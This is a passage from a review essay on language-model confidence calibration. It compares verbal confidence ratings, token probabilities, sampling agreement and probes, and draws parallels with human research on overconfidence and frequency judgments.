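On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right, but the gap varied widely across models and tasks. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% right. On the reading questions, GPT-o3 was 76% confident and 98% right. For the ready-made answers, 52% of which were true, Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average and GPT-o3 was 54% confident. The prompt presented these answers as the models' own earlier work, which may partly explain high ratings.

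The team kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies that said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan included no way to score them. The models expressed doubt more plainly in these replies than in any numerical rating, though 54 replies are too few to change the averages.

People have shown the same nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies in which people chose between two answers to general knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In 95 samples where researchers had picked the questions or hadn't explained how they chose them, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. In 35 samples where researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world,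 confidence was again 73% but accuracy was 72%. Juslin and colleagues argue that people who write quizzes favour trick questions, on which a normally reliable hunch gives the wrong answer.

This problem is probably worse in benchmarks for models, because the people who build them often look for things that models get wrong. The false answers in the study by Michael and colleagues came from a set built to test for hallucination. The 88% and 79% are therefore weak evidence of how overconfident models are on the questions users ask.

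### The lifespan task

In the lifespan task, models guess a person's age at death, and a guess is correct if it falls within a set number of years, called the radius. The task avoids trick questions by running through 808 combinations of sex, minimum age and radius. To calculate the true probability that a guess is correct, the researchers take each age within the radius, multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the results. They define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct.

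At a radius of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82.

The reasoning models did much better than the chat models.

| Lifespan task | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
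| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Ratings that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed almost equally well. They differed almost entirely in their confidence ratings. Between a question with a 90% ceiling and one with a 10% ceiling, overconfidence rose by about 13 points for the average reasoning model and 59 points for the average chat model. Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people, who become less overconfident when asked to consider why they might be wrong.

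Some of these results may reflect memorisation, since the life tables are public and a model that had memorised them could recall the right probability. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and half of those from GPT-o3. A person who consulted the table would also be well calibrated, but their rating would reflect the table rather than how sure they felt.

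Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of using the tables in one of 751 answers, yet its calibration error was only 0.040. The tendency to be most overconfident on the hardest questions also remained when the researchers removed all suspect answers.

### Rounding

The preference for multiples of 5% looks very human, and Michael and colleagues suggest that models learned it by imitating people. In the three models whose token probabilities they could examine, fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%. The rounding therefore seems to happen when the model writes the number, much as it does when a person turns a feeling into a percentage.

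Rounding also depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 18% of its ratings on the lifespan questions and 100% on the ready-made answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 29% and 99%. The difference is probably because the models can calculate a rating in the lifespan task, and if the result is 53%, they report 53%. With the ready-made answers, they had nothing to calculate and used round numbers. An unrounded rating may therefore reflect arithmetic rather than a finer sense of confidence.

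Rounding to the nearest 5% shifts a rating by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain a 25-point gap at the 1-year radius. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of its lifespan ratings and was still much more sensitive to difficulty than the average chat model.

### How noise produces a hard-easy effect

Psychologists call the pattern in the lifespan results the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence is greatest on hard tests and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. On questions with two options, their participants were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more.

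Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can explain this without any flaw in how people think about hard questions. They reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both with a model in which people report their true judgments with random error.

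Suppose someone has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a quiz and a 60% chance on the other half. They know which questions are which, but a quarter of the time they mistakenly report the other percentage as their confidence. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%, so overall they are neither overconfident nor underconfident.

If we sort the answers by difficulty, the person reports an average confidence of 82.5% on the easy questions and gets 90% right, which looks like underconfidence. On the hard questions, they report an average of 67.5% and get 60% right, which looks like overconfidence. If we instead sort the same answers by reported confidence, those rated 90% are right only 82.5% of the time. The person's slips produce all these mismatches without any bias about hard questions.

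What matters is that confidence moves less than accuracy does. Suppose a judge's average confidence on a test follows this rule:

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy

The judge's confidence is 50% on a test where they get 20% right, which is 30 points too high, and 85% on a test where they get 90% right, which is 5 points too low. Confidence changes from too high to too low at 80% accuracy. A straight line through the models' results at 1 and 20 years has a similar form, with an intercept of 0.29 and a slope of 0.56.

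Merkle worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across several tests:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard-easy effect means that this quantity is negative, which happens whenever the slope of confidence on accuracy is below 1. Almost every judge meets that condition. An undergraduate who clicks through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes meets it, because their ratings are unrelated to the questions. Even a perfect judge usually meets it. Someone who has a 75% chance of getting each of twenty questions right, and reports 75% confidence every time, will look underconfident if they happen to get 17 right and overconfident if they happen to get 13 right. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use the effect to distinguish one kind of judge from another.

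The human data support this. Juslin and colleagues found a clear hard-easy effect even with randomly drawn questions, but the effect nearly vanished from their own laboratory's data when they corrected for chance and for the fact that errors at the ends of the scale can go only one way. Harvey (1997) objected to the wider argument from noise, saying that people who call overconfidence a statistical artefact seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

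### What a shared hard-easy effect can show

A one-line program that prints "60%" after every answer also shows a hard-easy effect. It is 50 points overconfident on a hard test where 10% of its answers are right, and 30 points underconfident on an easy test where 90% are right. The program has no credences, so finding the effect in both people and models can't show that their ratings measure the same thing, or that the models' ratings measure a belief at all.

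The size of the hard-easy effect is more useful, at least in the lifespan task. Michael and colleagues compare ratings with calculated probabilities, so luck does not affect the result and a perfect judge would show no effect. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, which means that its confidence hardly responded to difficulty, much like the one-line program but with a number nearer 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, which a constant rating could not produce, though memorised tables could. A missing hard-easy effect is better evidence that a rating tracks something than an effect shared with people is.

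"Noise" may also mean different things for people and for models. A person who answers the same question twice may give two different ratings. Michael and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-o3, so the random draw of tokens contributed very little. Something more systematic, such as giving a standard number for questions of a certain type, must have made most of the models' ratings insensitive to difficulty.

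For a better comparison, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and models the same yes-or-no reasoning problems, generated for the study and unlikely to be in any training data. People got 66% right and were 70% confident. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate but far more overconfident. When people said they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, close to the figure for those two models when they said they were certain.

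Below full confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, while that of GPT-4o and GPT-o1 fell by about 25. So as confidence fell, people became less overconfident and the models became more overconfident. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a model can't detect gaps in its training data. A more mundane explanation is that the models used only the top of the scale. The study counts a model's rating of 80% to 90% as low confidence, and if a model's ratings for all its uncertain answers fall in that range, each point of confidence has to cover a larger difference in accuracy.

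The study also found almost no correlation (0.082) between the questions that people were sure about and the ones that models were sure about. The ratings could still measure the same property, since two people with different educations would also be sure about different things. If anything, the result counts against the idea that models simply reproduce the confidence that people would have in the same answer.

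### Newer models

Later models don't all err in the same direction. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private and gave them to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category and had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released around the same time, was badly overconfident and scored 0.367. Picking one of the four options at random and always giving 25% confidence would produce an expected score of 0.1875. Five models scored higher, which is worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

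More reasoning helped here too. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. One category of questions covered things the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models tended to give a confidence of 25%, although they guessed right more often than that. In a question with four options, "25%" may be a conventional way of writing "I don't know", in which case it is weak evidence of how the model weighed the options.

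*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) found that confidence ratings depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Lee took handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from three students aged 17, 28 and 45. Six models had to match each text to an age and gender and rate their confidence. Five were frontier or near-frontier systems in mid-2026, and the sixth was the older GPT-4o. Lee scored 3,225 responses under several conditions. The first two columns below come from the plain version of the task, where chance is 33%, and the last column pools four versions.

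| Model | Right | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident. Within each model, confidence was almost unrelated to whether an answer was right, and for three of the models, more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. Lee describes confidence as a trait of the model. Post-training is a plausible source of this trait. Lee cites Xiaohu Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training on rewards tends to produce overconfidence.

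The negative correlations need careful interpretation because Lee chose texts whose style conflicts with the writer's age. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. These are trick questions in Juslin and colleagues' sense, and people might also be most confident when they get them wrong, but Lee had no human comparison group. The correlations also come from repeated judgments of only three texts, so they are a poor test of whether confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers in general. The differences between models are harder to attribute to the choice of texts, because every model read the same three.

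Lee also told the models the true ages afterwards and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. A model's fluent explanation of an error is therefore poor evidence of how it arrived at its rating.

Ratings can still be informative on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave each a probability of success and, after an audit removed 13, tried to resolve the remaining 87. The probabilities separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, even though the model had excluded everything it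 rated below 50%.

Nobody had solved these problems, so the model can't have remembered the answers. But it may have learned from the mathematical literature which conjectures look approachable, and a rating based on that would describe the problem more than the model's own chances of solving it. Asking mathematicians, or a different model, to rate the same conjectures would help separate these two explanations. If their ratings predicted this model's successes equally well, there would be little reason to think its ratings drew on anything particular to itself.

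## Whether different measures of a model's confidence agree

A model's confidence rating, its token probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers and the reading of an internal probe could all measure one underlying credence. If they do, they should rank the same questions in much the same order, even if one scale runs higher than another. This is Campbell and Fiske's test of convergent validity. Small models mostly fail it. The evidence on larger models is more encouraging but patchy, and most of it concerns how well each measure predicts right answers rather than whether the measures agree.

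### Three ways of asking the same model

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave five small Qwen2.5 models 3,000 questions each, half of them factual and half mathematical. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For every question, the researchers asked for the model's confidence in three formats:

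- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The minimum rank correlation between each pair of formats was set at 0.60 before the study was run. The numbers and the labels correlated at 0.126, the labels and the choices at 0.247, and the numbers and the choices at −0.069.

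The answer-or-pass format asks for a decision, and the points imply a level of confidence at which the decision should change. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero, so answering had a better expected score than passing only if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. A respondent who is 90% sure and wants points should therefore answer, for an expected gain of 0.7 points. But the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions where they had given a confidence rating of 90 or higher.

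Caution alone is an unlikely explanation, because to pass at 90% confidence, a respondent would have to care at least 4.5 times as much about losing a point as about gaining one. Perhaps these small models couldn't work out what the points implied, or treated "pass" as a safe reply regardless of the question. Either would make their choices a faulty measure of confidence. But if the choices do reflect the models' credences, the ratings are faulty, so the mismatch shows that at least one measure is wrong but not which one.

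The correlations are low partly because the numerical ratings varied little. Of the 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. A choice between two options also can't reproduce a graded ranking exactly. Near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model holds several conflicting credences, but good evidence that a score in one format doesn't mean the same thing as a score in another, so measurement invariance fails even within a single model.

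Ghosh and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. They trained linear probes on the model's activations from just before it began to answer. The raw ratings correlated with the probe readings at only 0.086, but the probes and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most cases.

The agreement between the probes and the samples does not show that they measured the model's real confidence and that the ratings missed it, because the researchers trained the probes to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. That training guarantees some agreement between the two. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the question. On factual questions, the probes did no better than this classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, at the network depth where the probes first became informative.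 An obscure name in the question may be enough to predict inconsistent answers. A discriminant check should rule out rival properties like this one, which is close to familiarity.

### How an uninformative rating can look well calibrated

On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three kinds of measure, verbal confidence had the lowest expected calibration error. It also had the worst Brier score. A formula that Allan Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973 explains how both can be true. Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts:

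Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, we sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. Group k has n_k of the N answers and a stated confidence of f_k, and a share o_k of its answers are right. The overall share of right answers is ō.

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when success rates differ more between the groups, meaning confidence better separates questions the respondent gets right from those it gets wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the respondent is right overall.

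The three forecasters described earlier each got 12 of 20 questions right, so the uncertainty for each is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Forecaster A, who says 60% every time, has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so the Brier score is also 0.24. Forecaster B, who says 90% on ten questions and 30% on the other ten, also has a reliability of 0 but a resolution of 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.15. Forecaster C, who gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, has the highest possible resolution, 0.24, but a reliability of 0.36, which raises the score to 0.36. ECE can't distinguish A from B because it leaves out resolution.

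For the Qwen models, the figures were:

| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal labels | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models answered about 28% of these questions correctly, which gives an uncertainty of 0.202. The verbal labels removed about 16% of that uncertainty, and sampling agreement removed about 32%. Sampling agreement had twice the calibration error of the verbal labels, but its reliability term was very small compared with its advantage in resolution.

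Much of the labels' good calibration also came from the researchers recalibrating them separately for each model and task. If a model answers "certain" to nearly every question and is right 28% of the time, recalibration changes "certain" to roughly 28%. The model then looks well calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish one question from another. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, no recalibrated label exceeded 50%. A low ECE obtained this way reflects the researchers' information about the model's accuracy, and is little evidence of whether the model had that information itself.

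### Token probability also depends on the prompt

When a rating and a token probability disagree, a natural interpretation is that the token probability is the model's actual confidence and the rating is a distorted report of it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested whether token probability is stable enough to support this interpretation.

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 comparisons. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence rating in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the rating and the correctness mark fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different pieces of text. These included the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability, followed by "Guess:".

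The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The ratings were the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that the ratings were the better guide to right answers if they used the bare question, but that token probability was better if they used the original prompt.

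After the bare question, the two measures differed in AUROC by an average of 0.145, and switching to the original prompt changed that gap by an average of 0.189. For ECE, the gap averaged 0.304 and the change 0.287. On each metric, the switch clearly reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 comparisons. The AUROC result matters most because it shows that changing the prompt altered which answers looked more certain than others, as well as raising the confidence values.

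Telling the model to reply with a short guess, without mentioning confidence, closed most of the gap in AUROC. This is probably because a chat model usually responds to a bare question with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to a two-word answer even when its full sentence would contain the same answer.

Careful design can reduce the problem. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction as the baseline, the movement in AUROC fell to 0.050, with no clear reversals. It averaged 0.043 in a multiple-choice version, where the answer is a single letter. But the effect was at least as large in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as in smaller ones. No prompt is neutral, and researchers have to prompt a model to get a token probability just as they do to get a rating, so a gap between the two doesn't show that the model is misreporting its confidence.

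Ratings proved just as sensitive to phrasing. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. A correct answer in the dataset's standard wording got 11 points more confidence than the same answer under another accepted name. A correct answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. So the choice between two correct names made more difference than the choice between right and wrong. (The models also rated their own wrong answers slightly above another model's.)

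Some gaps between the measures are very large even on multiple-choice questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared confidence ratings with token probabilities in five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, average ratings were 25 to 60 points above average token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. On easier tests, neither measure consistently had lower calibration error.

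The ratings can be fragile. In the same study, after one rewording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test, so an average over the readable replies would have left out almost all of them. Measures based on token probabilities also depend on researchers' choices. Karmakar and Chatterjee had to decide whether to count only the probability assigned to valid answer letters, and that decision alone changed ECE by 0.149 on average.

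### Ratings stuck at the top of the scale

The many high ratings in the Qwen study are typical of small models. In the preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Cacioli calls this saturation. Token probabilities predicted almost none of the variation in the ratings, but the ratings hardly varied.

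Asking for confidence in words worked even worse than asking for numbers. When Cacioli switched to ten verbal categories, accuracy fell from 59–76% to under 5% in five of the seven models. This drop is better evidence about the prompt than about what the models knew. The prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" and forbade any explanation, so they may have chosen a category without giving an answer.

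The models' ratings carried some information about which answers were unreliable. Across the seven models, the average rating for a question correlated at 0.50 with its difficulty. Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compared several measures on the same 1,000 trivia questions in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, versus 0.701 for a measure of how widely it spread its probability across possible first tokens and 0.837 for the best probe.

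Cacioli then trained the model to state confidence levels that matched how often it got each practice question right in ten attempts. A preregistered version of the training failed because it left out most of the questions that called for low confidence. With those questions restored, the AUROC of the ratings rose to 0.774, while training on the same confidence levels in shuffled order left it at chance. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Training can therefore make ratings agree with sampling, and in a model trained this way, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that both reflect a credence the model already had.

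Clinical psychologists deal with something like saturation when a patient answers "true" to every item on a questionnaire. Personality tests such as the MMPI-3 include validity scales for this purpose, and clinicians check them before they interpret any other score. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapted the idea for models. The screen divides a model's answers into right and wrong and its ratings into high and low, then looks for three patterns:

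- Blanket confidence: the model gives high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers.
- Blanket doubt: it gives low confidence to at least half of its right answers.
- Inversion: it gives low confidence to a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

The screen labels a model's confidence Invalid if one of these patterns is statistically secure, and Indeterminate if the figures cross a cut-off but there is too little data to be sure. Confidence counts as Valid only if it is also measurably higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Accurate models are hard to classify because they make so few errors. Establishing blanket confidence takes at least 35 wrong answers if the model is highly confident in all of them, and 139 if it is highly confident in exactly 95% of them.

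For ratings from 0 to 100, the screen's result depends heavily on the threshold for high confidence. Cacioli applied the screen to 33 models that had answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The median model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. With a threshold of 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid. With thresholds between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. The seven small models in the saturation study failed an earlier version of the screen at a threshold of 50, so their failure doesn't set them apart from much larger models. Passing at a high threshold is also weak evidence that a model's ratings are informative. Gemma 3 12B is Valid at a threshold of 95, but its ratings have an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to chance.

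Cacioli also corrected the screen's most striking result. The first version reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. In one part of that test, R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, and the software had recorded each refusal as a confident wrong answer. In the corrected analysis, R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers when asked whether to keep them, which is the opposite of most models' problem. Cacioli also withdrew the evidence that the screen predicts how useful a model's confidence will be, because the screen's results and the measure of usefulness had come from the same responses.

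The screen can detect a rating that carries no information about accuracy, which is reason enough not to build a system on that rating. But failing the screen doesn't show that the rating fails to express a belief, because someone who is sincerely certain of everything they say would fail too.

### Whether larger models do better

These results come from small models and bare prompts, so they may not hold for larger models or more detailed prompts. Cacioli acknowledges this limitation in the saturation study, which didn't test whether a more detailed prompt would help. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' ratings changed less when researchers reworded the request.

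*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. The researchers gave the same trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and kept 99 after checking the answers. The confidence ratings given with the answers had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, far higher than for any of the small models. These figures are imprecise because the two models made only 17 errors between them. When the researchers asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the stated probabilities moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. The wording did affect the stated probabilities, but this is much less disagreement than the near-zero correlations in the Qwen study.

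Sampling agreement did worse than the ratings in both models, with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.765. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which used ten samples per question, also found that agreement did worse than ratings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC was 0.851 for ratings and 0.749 for agreement.

Ratings also did better for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, and slightly worse for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse order. But the advantage doesn't hold on every task, since the same four models' ratings scored only 0.62 to 0.75 on the study's other benchmarks.

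Sampling agreement can have a low AUROC and still be a good measure of belief. In 6 of the 17 errors that Meyer and colleagues examined, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Such agreement is misleading as a sign of accuracy, but it is what a firmly held false belief would produce. If the model also gave such an answer a low confidence rating, the rating would predict accuracy better, but it would still be unclear which of the two measured what the model believed.

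Newer models improve for different reasons. In the MMLU results for the 33 models, reported in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. On the confident errors that Opus 4.5 still made, its average confidence rating fell from 89 to 81, so it had become better at doubting them. Gemma's AUROC rose even more, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but mostly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions its predecessor had confidently gotten wrong. On the rest, its confidence hardly changed.

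A model's size also doesn't reliably predict its score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649 in the atlas, well below two open models from the same company. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both recent commercial models.

Twenty models in the atlas also took the test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Across those models, the AUROC of the confidence ratings correlated at 0.88 between two samples of MMLU questions. The same AUROC correlated at −0.07 with how well the keep-or-withdraw choices tracked right answers. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the ratings are reliable, but the two methods don't converge. Different subject matter may explain some of this, because the keep-or-withdraw test used its own questions. Many of the models also made too few errors on that test for a precise score.

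Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In the four models that didn't reason first, token probability predicted right answers better than ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings.

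Averaged over all eight models, the ratings predicted the model's later decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher, whereas token probability predicted both about equally well. Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with token probability. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

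Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly reflects readiness to stand by an answer. Such a rating could still measure belief. A person with misplaced confidence would also give ratings that predicted their choices better than they predicted whether the person was right, and we would still say the ratings expressed what the person believed. If so, the ratings come closer to a credence than token probability does. Alternatively, a general willingness to commit may both raise the ratings and make the model more likely to stand by its answers, without any judgment about the particular answer.

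The comparison is weaker in models that reason before answering, because token probability is a poor standard once the reasoning has settled the answer. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tried measures that need only the written text. One estimates whether the right answer is likely to be among the candidates a model proposes, and another tracks how closely the reasoning converges on an answer. In tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ratings added information about correctness beyond these two measures in only 6 of 18 settings. The ratings may have been mostly noise, or they may have duplicated what the other measures had already captured, which would be a form of agreement. Correlating the measures question by question would help distinguish these explanations. Outside researchers can rarely do that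 for the full set of measures in commercial models, because the companies don't give them access to the activations and often withhold the token probabilities.

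## Frequency judgments

A confidence rating concerns one answer. A frequency judgment concerns a whole set of answers, as when a researcher asks how many of fifty questions the respondent got right. Someone who has a credence in each answer can work out the reply, because the expected number of right answers is the sum of the credences:

expected number right = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₀

A person who averages 67% confidence over fifty questions should expect about 33 right answers, even if the answers tend to be right or wrong together. In practice, people usually estimate a much lower number.

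### Confident in each answer, doubtful about the total

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 questions with two options each. Fifty were general knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 were about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and covered every possible pair from 25 large cities drawn at random. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, and after every fifty questions they estimated how many of the fifty they had got right.

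| | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Number right, out of 50 | about 26 | about 36 |
| Estimated number right, out of 50 | about 25 | about 27 |

On the general knowledge questions, the students' confidence ratings were 14 points too high, but their estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were off by only about one. On the questions about cities, their confidence ratings were almost perfect, but their estimates of the number correct were about nine too low.

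Gigerenzer and colleagues say this happens because people draw on different experience for each question. A student who doesn't know the two cities' populations looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. Among large West German cities, the one with the team was bigger in 91% of such pairs, so a student who has picked up this pattern should be about 91% confident. The relevant experience, or reference class, for this rating is German cities. For the estimated total of correct answers, it is quizzes, which people know contain trick questions. The usual clues fail on a tricky quiz, so the confidence ratings are too high, but the estimated totals already allow for the tricks. When the pairs are chosen at random, there are no tricks, so the estimated totals are too low.

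One objection is that the two scales differ, since ratings could not go below 50% while totals could go down to zero. In a second experiment with 97 new students, the researchers gave 47 of them a rating scale that started at 0%. Those students gave ratings below 50% for only 1.1% of their answers, and the gap remained.

When students estimated their total after every two questions instead of every fifty, the gap between average confidence and estimated success fell from 18.9 to 6.9 points on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the city questions. This counts against the alternative explanation that people have a single inner sense of how they are doing and translate it differently into percentages and totals, because the gap should then be the same for any number of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people can remember two ratings and use them to estimate the total. That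 is plausible, but after two questions the only possible totals are 0, 1 and 2, so students had no way to express a slight doubt.

The students' accurate estimates of their total scores on general knowledge may also have been partly luck. In the first experiment, they estimated that they had answered about half the questions correctly on both sets, although their scores differed by more than nine answers. Someone who always answered "about half" would have seemed accurate on the general knowledge questions and badly underconfident on the city questions. In the second experiment, the estimates did vary with difficulty, rising from 52% to 64% while accuracy rose from 56% to 75%.

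Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky accepted that the gap exists. In their 1996 exchange with Gigerenzer, they credited an earlier researcher named May with reporting it first (quoted at length in Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). They disagreed with Gigerenzer about what it means. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer argues that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, because the probability of a single event and a relative frequency are different things. On that view, a person can be 90% sure of each answer and expect 75% of them to be right without making a mistake.

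That defence doesn't work for anyone who treats the ratings as credences, because a person's credences have to add up to the number of answers that person expects to be right. In the second experiment, the researchers told the students that 90% should mean that 90% of such answers were right. The gap persisted, and 67 of the students estimated that some of the answers they had rated 100% were wrong. Most of these students explained afterwards that they had been completely sure of each answer, but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

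So at least one of the two replies doesn't come straight from the person's credences, and the two questions may measure different things even in people. A rating seems to be mostly about the cities, and a total mostly about how well the person does on quizzes. If a language model's ratings and totals disagree, that is weak evidence that it has no beliefs, because people's ratings and totals disagree too.

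### Three things called frequency

In research on language models, "frequency" can refer to how many answers a model estimates it got right, how often it gives a particular answer when asked repeatedly, or how a problem is worded.

Of these, only the model's stated estimate of how many answers it got right is a judgment about its own performance. Researchers can compare that estimate with the actual score.

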